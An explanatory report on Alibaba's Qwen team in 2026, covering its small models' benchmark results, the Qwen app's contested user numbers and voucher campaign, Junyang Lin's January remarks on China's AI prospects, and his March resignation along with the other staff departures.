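Wallstreetcn exaggerated when it wrote that the series surpassed gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. According to Qwen's own figures, the 9-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120B on a test of graduate-level science (81.7 to 80.1) but much lower on programming (65.6 to 82.7).

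Measuring intelligence by size also leaves out how long the small models reason before they answer. The 9-billion-parameter model produced about 260 million tokens during the Artificial Analysis tests, three times as many as the flagship. Brand and Lambert likewise found that the small models "overthink". The small models also made up answers at high rates, 82% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

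Even so, a model that could read images and reason now fitted on an ordinary laptop. Willison found the models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters "notably effective" for their size, and the 2-billion-parameter model took up only 1.27 gigabytes when compressed. Small models had produced much of Qwen's lead in downloads, and the team was further ahead in small models than ever when Lin left.

### How many people used the app?

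Most of the Qwen app's rapid growth can't have come from Qwen3.5, because Alibaba still described the app as running on Qwen3 during the first week of its February promotion. Alibaba had created the app in November 2025 by renaming and refreshing its existing apps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba’s Qwen App Debuts Strongly in Effort to Rival ChatGPT*.

When Lin resigned, Pan and Chen reported that the app had 203 million monthly users in February, up from 31.05 million in January, according to AICPB, a website that tracks AI products. But Alibaba (2026) had claimed more than 100 million in mid-January.

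Two other research firms, Xsignal and QuestMobile, published estimates. KrASIA reported Xsignal's in *Alibaba's Qwen app hits 40 million users* (2025), and Michigan Public (2026) and TechNode (2026) reported QuestMobile's.

| Period | Users | Who gave the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 40 million a month | Xsignal | First 30 days after launch |
| January 2026 | 31 million a month | AICPB | Mobile app |
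| Mid-January 2026 | over 100 million a month | Alibaba | PC and mobile |
| 7 February 2026 | 73.5 million a day | QuestMobile | That day only |
| 16 February 2026 | 30 million a day | AICPB | Highest day of the holiday |
| February 2026 | 203 million a month | AICPB | Mobile app |
| February 2026 | over 300 million a month | Alibaba | "All platforms" |
| May 2026 | 167 million a month | QuestMobile | Separate AI apps, without plug-ins or functions built into phones |

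Part of the 70 million gap in January arises because AICPB's figure was for the mobile app, while Caixin notes that Alibaba's included people who used Qwen on a PC. But PC users seem unlikely to account for all of it.

AICPB's estimates may also be too low. Its highest daily figure for February was less than half of QuestMobile's figure for a single day early in the campaign, and it fits poorly with AICPB's own monthly total. If no more than 30 million people opened the app on any day, the 203 million monthly users opened it on about four days at most, on average. That is possible if many people came only for a free drink, but it is at least as plausible that the daily estimate is too low.

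The jump from 31 million to 203 million therefore probably overstates the growth. Alibaba's own figures roughly tripled over the same period, from over 100 million to the 300 million Alibaba Cloud reported with the company's quarterly results. That comparison is also uncertain, because "all platforms" may cover more than PC and mobile. The growth was substantial on any of these figures, but Alibaba paid for much of it.

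### Three billion yuan of bubble tea

In January Alibaba had connected the app to its shopping, travel and payment services. A user could ask for a drink in one sentence, and the app would find a shop through Taobao Instant Commerce, Alibaba's fast delivery service, apply any discounts and take payment through Alipay once the user confirmed. At the launch, Jia Wu, who ran the app, used it to order 40 cups of bubble tea.

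On 6 February Alibaba began offering incentives worth 3 billion yuan (about $430 million) for such orders. Users received vouchers worth 25 yuan, and the service crashed on each of the first two days after the launch, according to a timeline in *千问帮我* by the blogger 斑点鱼 (2026). Michigan Public reported that orders overwhelmed some takeaway shops.

The app handled more than 120 million orders in the first six days, according to *Qwen App’s CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders* (Wang, 2026), an article on Alibaba's own news site. Nearly half came from counties and rural areas. About 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first-ever online purchase. By the end of the holiday, total orders had reached nearly 200 million. If Alibaba spent the whole budget, it spent about 15 yuan, or roughly $2, per order.

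Competitors were spending too. Tencent put 1 billion yuan into its chatbot Yuanbao, and Baidu put 500 million into its assistant, according to the Asia Society. Morgan Stanley estimated the four biggest companies' combined spending at more than 8 billion yuan.

Alibaba's campaign was the largest of these three, but its Qwen app finished well behind ByteDance's Doubao in daily users. According to AICPB figures in Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026), Doubao passed 100 million daily users on 16 February, while Yuanbao peaked at 50 million and Qwen at 30 million. Doubao had a partnership with the Spring Festival Gala, one of China's most-watched television programmes, and answered 1.9 billion queries during the broadcast. Even QuestMobile's higher figure for Qwen, 73.5 million, is below Doubao's peak.

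Qwen did better at keeping the users it had gained. It still had 22 million daily users on 21 February, after the smallest drop of the three, and AICPB credited its focus on everyday tasks. Morgan Stanley was more sceptical, according to Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026). The bank pointed out that Alibaba had repeatedly extended the vouchers, eventually to 3 March, so the numbers couldn't yet show whether people would stay without them.

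Later figures suggest that many did. Qwen grew fastest among China's leading AI apps in the first quarter, according to QuestMobile data reported in *China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026). In May, more than two months after the vouchers ended, it was the second-largest, with 167 million monthly users, behind Doubao with 382 million.

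## Why did Lin doubt in January 2026 that China would overtake the United States in AI?

On 10 January 2026, Lin said at a summit in Beijing that the world's leading AI company in three to five years was unlikely to be Chinese. The summit, AGI-Next, was hosted by Tsinghua University and the start-up Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, five weeks before the first Qwen3.5 model came out. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) ChinaTalk published an abridged English transcript, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

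Lin shared the panel with three others. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai and a Tsinghua professor, had worked with Lin on M6. Shunyu Yao, who joined by video, had recently moved from OpenAI to Tencent. Qiang Yang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, had seen several earlier AI booms come and go. The moderator, Guangmi Li, finished by asking how likely it was that in three to five years "the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team", and what would have to change first.

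### The number he gave

Lin called this "a dangerous question" because speakers at such events aren't supposed to be negative about everything. After discussing compute and appetite for risk, he concluded that the chance was small but real. When Li pressed him for a number, Lin said, "I think it's 20%," and called even this "already very optimistic".

Many news reports gave a lower figure. Liu's CNN analysis, *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent". Business Today (2026), relaying Bloomberg, and OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US* also give "less than" 20%. But two other translations of the discussion support ChinaTalk's. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* gives 20%, and Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), which used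 a transcript by the Chinese outlet Quantum Bit, gives "about 20%".

Lin most likely said 20% and meant it as a generous figure. If so, "less than 20%" is a fair summary of his view, though probably not his words. Wallstreetcn's own introduction has "within 20%", and a Chinese phrase with that meaning could have produced both versions.

Reports also differed on what the 20% chance referred to. Business Today describes it as the odds of overtaking American companies through "fundamental breakthroughs", but Li had asked who would be ahead, regardless of how. Li's wording was slightly loose, since he asked first about the position three to five years from now and then about the chance "over the next 3–5 years". The second version is more likely to come true, because it would include a Chinese company leading for a month in 2028 and falling behind again by 2030.

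Wallstreetcn attributes the 20% ceiling to "several core figures". In the transcripts, only Lin names a number.

### Compute, customers and risk

Lin pointed mainly to compute, saying that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much as China. He also thought that OpenAI and other American labs put a huge amount of theirs into research for the next generation of models, while "just fulfilling delivery requirements" took up most of what Chinese labs had.

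These two differences multiply:

research gap = (US compute ÷ Chinese compute) × (US research share ÷ Chinese research share)

Suppose, for illustration, that an American lab has ten times the compute of a Chinese lab and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese lab uses a tenth of its own. The American lab then has 50 times as much compute for research. The gap matters most for unproven ideas, because a lab may have to train many models that fail before it finds one that works.

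Lin gave no source for his ratio, and its upper end is ten times its lower end. It is also unclear whether "ours" meant China's compute or Alibaba's. He couldn't see how OpenAI divided its chips, and American labs also serve customers. He may have had a motive for stressing the shortage, since an analyst cited in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) suspected the speakers of lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips.

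There is good evidence that the shortage was real, whatever its exact size. Liu reports that American export controls kept China from getting Nvidia's best chips or the equipment to make comparable ones, and that Chinese chipmakers couldn't produce enough to fill the gap. Washington had approved sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but Beijing had so far given Alibaba and other large companies only conditional permission to buy it. Jingren Zhou admitted in March that resources at Alibaba had been tight, according to Recode China AI.

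Lin also argued that Americans were more willing to take risks. Wealthy Americans had put money into early electric cars even though the roofs leaked and people died in accidents. He believed that wealthy people in China would have chosen something safer, although he thought his younger colleagues were bolder.

He also thought a shortage of chips could help poor labs by forcing them to make their algorithms and infrastructure work well together. Rich labs, in his view, wasted chips on models that turned out to be useless. Qwen3.5's form of attention, which needed less computation, was an example of the efficiency he meant. Lin hoped that Chinese companies might go further and design models and chips together.

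Alibaba had already missed one chance to do this. In 2021 its chip team asked Lin whether large models would still be Transformers in three years, the time it took to produce a new chip. He replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Nearly all of today's language models still use the Transformer design, and Lin told the panel that he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

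Efficient methods are hard to keep secret, though, especially for companies that publish their models. The Chinese AI investor Kai-Fu Lee said in a March interview carried by NetEase that all the American companies had studied DeepSeek's work when it appeared. A richer lab can use the same methods on many more chips.

### What the other panellists thought

Yao considered the probability of a Chinese lead "quite high". He said Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever someone else discovers and often do it better, as they had in manufacturing and electric cars. But he attached several conditions, including that China make advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and have business customers who would pay more for software.

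Most of all, Yao wanted more people who would take big risks. He said Chinese researchers preferred problems already shown to be solvable, such as pre-training, over open problems, such as giving models long-term memory. Earlier in the discussion, he had named OpenAI as the company most likely to find the next major approach by 2027, according to Geopolitechs. So Yao and Lin agreed about the obstacles and differed mainly over how likely China was to overcome them.

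Qiang Yang was also hopeful. He pointed to the internet, which began in America but led to successful Chinese products such as WeChat. He was more confident about consumer apps than about business software. His argument supports the view that China could lead in using AI, even if no Chinese company has the best model.

Tang's view was closer to Lin's. In his opening talk, he had warned that the gap with the United States "might still be widening", because the success of China's open models drew attention away from closed American ones. On the panel, he put his hopes in young researchers and called for conditions that gave them more time to innovate. He gave the example of Lin, who was still busy with delivery work.

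Tang also described how America's advantage might shrink. If each increase in compute brings a smaller improvement, progress depends on how much intelligence a lab gets from its resources. A lab with ten times the chips would still be better off, but by less than before.

### How far behind was China by late 2026?

Researchers have tried to measure the lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. Epoch AI made a similar comparison using its own capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with published questions from those with private ones. Lee gave his own estimate in the March interview, and Shen reported another in June in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*.

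| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, in NetEase | Chinese and American models | about 6 months on average |
| Shen | Chinese and American models | 100 days |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
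| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |

The private benchmarks deserve extra weight because developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look better than it is. The lag in ordinary use may therefore be longer than the three or four months that most of these estimates suggest. The estimates also leave out any stronger model that a company has not released.

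Some open-weight models are American. Raschka put one of them, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot. American compute doesn't guarantee a better open model, at least when a company has other priorities.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence against Lin's pessimism. At its launch on 24 October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, was ahead. No open-weight model had come so close to the top. (These scores aren't comparable with those from February, when the much older Claude Opus 4.6 also had 53. Artificial Analysis has presumably made the index harder since then.)

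By 4 December the gap between Kimi and the top closed models had grown to 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The most likely reason is that American companies had since released stronger models, although another change to the index could explain part of the increase.

Kimi also did less well with real users than on benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 65.7, well above GPT-6 Astra's 58.2 and just below Opus 5.5's 66.4. But *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reported in November that Kimi came only 13th on Agent Arena, though it was first among open-weight models. That ranking is based on signs such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands in more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave Kimi long tasks.

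### Catching up and taking the lead

A short lag doesn't refute Lin, because a country can stay three months behind for five years without ever leading. Lee compared the problem to landing on the moon, which is hardest the first time. Once a lab has shown that something works, others can reach the same result much more easily, even without the details. They can study how the model behaves, train on its outputs or find their own method.

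This also explains how Chinese labs can have far less compute than American ones and still be only a short time behind. A lab that follows others avoids most of the failed experiments, which are expensive. Once it catches up, it has no one to follow and must pay for its own failures. Lin's compute figures are therefore more useful for judging China's chances of taking the lead than for judging how far behind it is.

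Lin and Yao drew opposite lessons from electric cars. Lin thought they showed that Americans would pay for an idea before it worked, while Yao thought they showed that China could arrive later and build a better product. Both are right about cars, but later carmakers had time to improve a fairly stable product, and AI has not slowed down enough to offer the same chance. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". If progress slows, as Tang thought it might, Yao's comparison will become much stronger.

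The leader can also charge more. Yao pointed out that businesses will pay a premium for a model that gets nine tasks in ten right over one that gets five, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. A company that falls a few months behind can therefore lose its best-paying customers, and with them some of the income it needs for chips.

Lin's doubts look reasonable so far. No Chinese model led any of the overall comparisons above, even in Kimi's best month. However, his 20% was a guess made under pressure, and the period it covers doesn't end until sometime between January 2029 and January 2031. Kimi's launch is a reason to put the chance of a brief Chinese lead somewhat higher than he did, but it is weaker evidence for a lasting one.

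### How the remarks went down at Alibaba

Little is known about how Alibaba's leaders reacted to Lin's remarks. The newsletter Recode China AI says the remarks probably did not directly cause his exit, but that people inside the company would have noticed them and that the publicity made his position harder. This is the newsletter's opinion, and it cites nobody at Alibaba to support it.

It is still plausible. Lin had been careful earlier in the discussion, when he said he couldn't comment directly on company strategy. But his complaint about delivery work touched on how Alibaba's own managers divide chips between customers and research. Asked whether the growing gap in compute frightened him, he said he could accept not having the strongest model in the world, as long as the model was useful to society. Alibaba was about to begin its costly promotion of the Qwen app, and its executives may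 not have liked that answer.

Against this, more than seven weeks passed before Lin resigned, and he was still recruiting for his team in late February.

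## What happened between 2 and 7 March 2026?

Junyang Lin resigned on the afternoon of 3 March, less than a day after his team released the small Qwen3.5 models, and announced it on X just after midnight. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, faced the Qwen team at an emergency meeting early the next afternoon. On 5 March he accepted the resignation in a letter to staff. The evidence for these events varies a good deal in quality (times are Beijing time):

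| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, evening | The Qwen team releases four small models | Public posts on X |
| 3 March, afternoon | Lin submits his resignation | Unnamed sources |
| 4 March, 00:11 | Lin announces that he is stepping down | Public post on X |
| 4 March, about 13:00 | Tongyi Lab holds an emergency meeting | Leaked accounts |
| 4 March, about 14:00 | Lin tells colleagues to keep working | Post to his private contacts, in 36Kr |
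| 5 March, morning | Eddie Wu writes to Tongyi Lab | Internal letter, quoted by several outlets |
| 7 March | Lin's last day at Alibaba | AI-generated summary on Caixin's website |

### From the release to the resignation

Lin gave no public sign on 2 March that he was about to leave. His team announced the four small models on X that evening, and he later thanked Elon Musk for praising them. On 3 March, according to KrASIA, he was still presenting small models on X.

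LatePost reported that Lin formally submitted his resignation that afternoon and that it surprised Alibaba. The news then reached a small circle within the Qwen team, according to the translation in Geopolitechs, and one colleague reportedly broke down in tears. 36Kr also dates the resignation to 3 March, but says that Qwen employees first learned of it on 4 March. Both accounts can be right if most of the team found out from Lin's post.

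Lin's post went up at 00:11 on 4 March and read, in full, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." By 4 a.m. it had more than 5,000 likes and 700 comments. Bowen Yu, the head of post-training, and several younger researchers resigned the same day.

Lin gave no reason and did not make clear whether he was leaving Alibaba or only his job on Qwen. City News Service's *Tech Chief of Alibaba's Qwen Team Abruptly Steps Down* (2026) still called this unclear later that day. Pan and Chen asked Lin and Alibaba for comment and got no reply.

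Some people doubted that Lin had left willingly. Chen Cheng, a Qwen contributor, replied to him on X, "I know leaving wasn't your choice," and other users wrote that Alibaba Cloud had pushed him out. *Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen* (Vonng, 2026) collects these posts, but they don't explain how anyone might have forced him to go. LatePost and 36Kr both reported that Lin submitted the resignation himself, and Alibaba later said in its letter that it had approved it.

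Chen's remark may still be true in a looser sense. Tongyi Lab was planning to take away part of Lin's authority, and someone who resigns over such a change may feel he had little choice. On the available evidence, Lin resigned and Alibaba did not dismiss him, but it is unclear how much pressure he was under.

### Why some reports say 3 March

Lin posted at 00:11 on 4 March Beijing time, which was 16:11 on 3 March in London and 08:11 on 3 March in California. This is presumably why the copy of the post embedded in KrASIA's article is dated 3 March. Vonng also uses that date.

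Lin submitted his resignation on 3 March, Beijing time, which adds to the confusion over dates. Reports that he resigned that day are therefore correct everywhere, but the date of his announcement was 3 March only in time zones west of China.

Accounts also differ on how soon Lin left after the release of the small models. Pan and Chen say he left two days later. Amelia and Denise (2026), in *A major shakeup of core talent at Alibaba raises the question*, say he left less than 24 hours later. He resigned a little under a day after the release, and the public announcement came a little over a day after it.

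### The emergency meeting

Tongyi Lab called its staff to an all-hands meeting on 4 March. KrASIA's adaptation of the 36Kr report says the meeting began around noon. The more direct translations in Geopolitechs and on Willison's blog give about 13:00, which is probably what 36Kr wrote.

Eddie Wu attended with Jingren Zhou, the head of the lab, and Fang Jiang (Jiang Fang in many reports), Alibaba's chief people officer. Members of the Qwen team and staff from the lab's other teams also attended.

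All the detailed accounts of what they said come from leaks. 36Kr's is the fullest and most careful, and Recode China AI adds several sharper remarks. Amelia and Denise quote still more, but their article, published on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, is a hostile commentary that mixes quotations with their own guesses. It is weak evidence of anyone's exact words, though it is good evidence of what people were passing around that week.

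Dayiheng Liu spoke for the team. 36Kr calls him the head of reinforcement learning, while DoNews, a Chinese news site, cites LatePost as saying that in March he ran pre-training and was acting head of post-training and coding. Both descriptions may be right, since reinforcement learning is part of post-training and Bowen Yu had just left. Liu stayed at Alibaba after asking awkward questions in March, and in September the company made him head of the Qwen language models, Osawa reported in *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*.

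Liu and his colleagues asked about the planned reorganisation, the arrival of Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind, the direction of the models, and resources. They wanted to know why outside customers seemed to get computing power more easily than they did.

Management mainly answered that Qwen was expanding. The executives denied that they were shrinking the team or that internal politics had played any part, and said the changes would require more resources. According to Amelia and Denise, the leaked notes included a remark that 100 people were "definitely not enough" for such an ambitious project. That is close to the Qwen team's actual size.

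The executives' claim about the size of the Qwen project could be true and still offer little to Lin. Tongyi Lab planned to merge parts of his team with other groups in the lab, which would put more people to work on Qwen but leave him in charge of fewer people. The claim also didn't address the staff's worries about who would run the project and how.

Jiang admitted that the company had explained the changes badly. She said that new people inevitably alter a team's structure, and that "we may not have handled this properly." This is among the most believable things management reportedly said, because it went against the company's interest and 36Kr's own sources also blamed poor communication for the tension.

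Her admission covered how Alibaba had handled the reorganisation. In the published accounts, no executive offered to drop the plan.

36Kr's report also quotes the line "I should have known about this earlier," apparently spoken by Eddie Wu. "This" most likely referred to the team's shortage of computing power, because Recode China AI says that he apologised for poor communication about it, and Amelia and Denise quote a remark blaming a problem in passing on information. If so, the chief executive was saying that he had not learned in time of a shortage in what he called his first priority.

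Recode China AI reports that Jingren Zhou suggested to his staff that he had himself been marginalised inside Alibaba. No other account includes this claim.

After the meeting, Hao Zhou's exact role and reporting line were still under discussion, according to 36Kr. Rumours that he would take over Lin's whole team had spread quickly, and Willison repeated a version that Willison said he hadn't confirmed. The executives said at the meeting that Alibaba would now coordinate model development and infrastructure across the whole group, an idea that reappeared in the next day's letter.

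### Could Lin have come back?

Around 14:00, about an hour after the meeting began, Lin posted on WeChat Moments, a feed that only a user's contacts can see. Geopolitechs translates the message as "Qwen brothers, just keep working as planned. Everything’s fine." He didn't say whether he would return.

Reports from the rest of that day differed on how final the departures were. 36Kr reported that senior managers were in close contact with Lin, and that he and Alibaba had not finalised the details of his departure. Willison thought everything was "still very much up in the air" and took the chief executive's presence at the meeting as a sign that Alibaba might yet keep some of the people who were leaving. Recode China AI's source said that Lin had not left the company, but the newsletter gave him little chance of coming back.

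Its reason was the "chief HR officer's" answer when someone at the meeting asked whether Lin could return. The officer replied that the company would put nobody on a pedestal and would not make exceptions at any cost. The newsletter doesn't name the officer, but Jiang holds that job. Amelia and Denise quote a longer version, in which the company could not accept "irrational demands" in order to keep someone. They also say HR asked employees what price they thought they were willing to pay.

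The two articles may well rely on the same leaked notes, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. 36Kr's published account of the meeting omits the exchange and reports only that there was no definite news about Lin's future.

If the wording is roughly right, Jiang ruled out meeting any conditions Lin might set for his return, but not the return itself. Nobody has reported whether he had set any conditions, or what they were. The team would still have understood from her answer that Alibaba was unlikely to give up the reorganisation to keep him.

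### The letter of 5 March

Eddie Wu ended the uncertainty on Thursday morning with an internal letter. Reuters and several other outlets reported its contents and agree on all the main points. The letter is the best-documented event of the week after Lin's own post.

A shareholder's forum post, *What's my take on Lin Junyang's departure?*, includes an English translation of the full text. McDonnell's *Inside Alibaba’s CEO-Led AI Task Force Initiative* has a more polished version. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*, which draws on a report in The Information, shares some sentences with McDonnell's version word for word. This suggests that both come from a single translation, perhaps Alibaba's own.

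The short letter, addressed to "Tongyi Lab colleagues", came less than two days after Lin submitted his resignation. It began by saying that the company had decided to approve the resignation and thanked him for his contributions. It gave no reason for his departure and named no replacement.

Jingren Zhou was to continue leading Tongyi Lab. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) says he would "temporarily take over" the lab, but he already ran it. DoNews, again citing LatePost, reports that he also temporarily filled Lin's position, which probably explains the mistake.

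The main new measure was the Foundation Model Task Force. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as Qwen, on which a company builds many products.) It had three members:

- Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba Group
- Jingren Zhou, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab
- Zeming Wu, chief technology officer of Alibaba Group

Some reports, including Li's China Daily article *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up* (2026), name the third member as "Fan Yu". This is Zeming Wu. The letter used Wu's nickname, Fanyu, as McDonnell explains.

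Li translates the group's name as "foundation model support group", which fits the letter better than "task force". The three men were to coordinate resources from across Alibaba to speed up model development, and the letter did not mention them designing or training models. McDonnell goes too far in writing that Alibaba had restructured its whole AI division and put its top executives in direct control. That description better suits the changes of later months, starting with the new business group that Alibaba formed 11 days after the letter.

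The task force did address one of the team's complaints. Jingren Zhou had told staff that resources were tight, and his title gave him authority only within the cloud business. Eddie Wu and Zeming Wu had group-wide roles, so they were better placed to move chips and people from elsewhere in the company. But the letter included no specific commitment of either.

It was equally general about open models. Alibaba would continue "to uphold our open-source model strategy", but that strategy had always allowed for closed models such as Qwen3-Max. Developers could conclude only that Alibaba would keep releasing some open models.

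The last two promises were to invest more in AI research and development and to recruit top talent faster. Eddie Wu justified them with a line that one English version translates as technological development "either advances or retreats" and the other as "standing still means falling behind". Alongside these promises, McDonnell mentions Alibaba's plan to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI infrastructure, but the letter contained no figures.

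The promise to recruit came a day after the Qwen team had questioned, among other things, the arrival of a senior outsider. The letter didn't mention Hao Zhou, the planned reorganisation or the other people who had resigned. In Li's article, an unnamed Alibaba insider said that Lin's responsibilities had changed because Qwen had grown from a model project into a strategic initiative for the whole group.

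### Lin's last day

Lin's last day was probably Saturday 7 March, when he also posted an emotional farewell on WeChat Moments. The date comes from a timeline that the magazine Caixin attached to its online profile of him. Caixin labels the timeline as AI-generated, and other parts of the same summary place his resignation in March 2024 and March 2025.

According to the timeline, Lin had also completed his resignation procedures and posted "A Toast to Myself" to his WeChat contacts by 3 March. The resignation claim conflicts with 36Kr, which found the details still open on 4 March, and is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's letter, since the company announced its approval only on 5 March. The 7 March date doesn't have this conflict, as it falls two days after the approval and three days before Caixin published the profile, but an automatic summary isn't enough to confirm it.

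## Who else left, and was it a mass exit?

Bowen Yu, the head of post-training, was the only other senior member of the Qwen team who clearly resigned on the same day as Junyang Lin. Many news reports also named Binyuan Hui, who had already left in January, and Kaixin Li, who seems to have been a research intern. 36Kr reported that some younger researchers resigned the same day as Lin, without naming them or giving a number.

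| Who | Work at Qwen | When they left | Next employer | Evidence for the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binyuan Hui | Head of coding models | January 2026 | Meta | LatePost and Reuters |
| Bowen Yu | Head of post-training | 4 March 2026 | ByteDance, according to media reports | LatePost |
| Kaixin Li | Contributor to vision and coding models | Announced on 4 March 2026 | Unknown | His own post |
| Younger researchers | Unknown | 4 March 2026 | Unknown | 36Kr |

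### Bowen Yu

Yu joined Alibaba's DAMO Academy in 2022 through Alibaba Star, a graduate recruitment scheme, straight after a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Tech Buzz China's profile *YU Bowen (郁博文)* (2026), he led the development of Qwen's chat models, which repeatedly ranked in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

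LatePost reported that Yu left on 4 March, and Reuters repeated this. Zhang gives 2 March, which would mean Yu left before Lin resigned. Much of Zhang's article matches LatePost's account, so the earlier date is probably a mistake. Lahiri (2026) also reports, in *Alibaba Expands Qwen AI Push, Rejects 'Collective Resignation' Claims*, that shortly after Lin's announcement, Yu said he was leaving.

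About a week later, Chinese media reported that Yu had joined ByteDance's research division, Seed, to run post-training for its team working on visual models and multimodal interaction (models that handle images, sound and text together). GMT8 Press' *Exposing a thousand questions, Yu Bowen joins ByteDance* (2026) relayed the news on 12 March and noted that ByteDance had not replied to a request for confirmation.

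KrASIA's *ByteDance hires former Qwen lead* calls the ByteDance job Yu's "first confirmed role" since leaving Alibaba, but it also says that he "reportedly" joined and that ByteDance had not responded. Tech Buzz China gives 12 March as his starting date, probably because the news came out that day. Its profile still placed him at ByteDance in June. Yu very likely did join, although ByteDance does not seem to have confirmed it at the time.

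If the reports are right, Yu probably went to work with a former colleague at Seed. Chang Zhou, previously Qwen's technical lead, heads multimodal interaction there, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Chang (周畅)* (2026).

### Binyuan Hui

Hui, born in 1999, entered university at 15 and first joined the DAMO Academy as an intern, according to Tech Buzz China's *HUI Binyuan (惠彬原)* (2026). He led Qwen-Coder, the team's programming models. According to a 36Kr report that Willison quotes in machine translation, he was responsible for training agents, from pre-training through post-training, and had recently worked on robotics.

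After Lin announced his departure, Hui wrote on X, "bye qwen, me too." *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) treats this as a resignation and lists Hui among the core members who followed Lin out, as does 36Kr.

Hui's post was a late farewell, as other evidence shows that he had left two months before. LatePost reported that he joined Meta in January, and a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also said he left that month. According to Geopolitechs' translation, LatePost also reported that Lin then took over the coding group himself. Lin would have had no reason to do so if Hui had still been running it.

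He can't have left in reaction to Lin's exit. He may have had some of the same complaints, but he did not answer Reuters' request for comment, and the published reports give no reason for his move.

### Kaixin Li and the unnamed researchers

Kaixin Li also posted a farewell on X, saying he was proud of what the team had achieved. 36Kr described him as a core contributor to Qwen3.5 and the team's vision and coding models, and listed him among the "core leaders" of parts of the project.

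Li's own website suggests a more junior position. He describes himself there as a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore and a research intern at Qwen, supervised by Hui. He was responsible for the coding abilities of Qwen3-VL, the vision model released in September 2025. He had also helped create ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of whether a model can find the right item on the screen of complicated professional software. The Qwen team used the test for two of its vision models.

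The site lists no new employer, but its latest news item dates from September 2025, so he may have had a permanent job by March. He clearly made a real contribution, but "core leader" is hard to reconcile with an internship. Recode China AI calls him "Lin Kaixin", so English-language readers may also see him under the wrong name.

Whether this was a mass exit depends more on the unnamed researchers, but there is less evidence about them. Willison's machine translation of 36Kr says that "many young researchers" resigned on the same day, while 36Kr's own English version says "several". Chinese often uses one expression for both, so the difference probably arose in translation. 36Kr's detailed account of the emergency meeting shows that it had good access to the team that day. But it wrongly listed Hui among those who left, so it may have mistaken other farewell posts for resignations too.

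### Was it a "collective resignation"?

According to Lahiri, by 9 March Alibaba had rejected the description "collective resignation" and said that the Qwen team remained stable. The phrase can mean that a group agreed to leave together or that many people left at once.

There is little sign that the researchers agreed to leave together. Lin's resignation surprised his colleagues, and Dayiheng Liu, who spoke for the staff at the emergency meeting, stayed with the company. Some team members showed support for Lin by posting "Qwen is nothing without its people", echoing a line that OpenAI employees used when their board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Posting the slogan did not by itself mean that they were resigning.

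Whether many people left at once depends on the size of the unnamed group 36Kr reported. Lin, Yu and Li alone make up about 3% of a team of slightly more than 100. If five to ten others left the same day, the total would be 8 to 13 people, or roughly a tenth of the team. That would be a serious loss for one day, but most of the team would remain.

Alibaba could have settled the matter by publishing the number of resignations, but Lahiri's report of its denial includes no figure. The word "stable" is vague enough to cover the loss of the team's leader and several researchers. On the available evidence, Alibaba was right that the team had not left together, but it overstated the team's stability.

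### How much of the leadership had gone?

The number of departures understates the damage, because some of the people who left were leaders. Lin led the whole team, and Yu led post-training. Hui had led coding, and Lin took on that job as well after January, so the coding group lost two leaders in about two months.

Liu seems to have stayed on as head of pre-training, and reportedly also filled in as head of post-training and coding in March. Having one person cover all three shows how few senior people remained, at least for a while. Hao Zhou was to take over post-training.

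None of the people named as leaving led infrastructure or the vision models. This matters because the software for a large training run is hard to replace quickly, and the person who built it often knows best why it fails.

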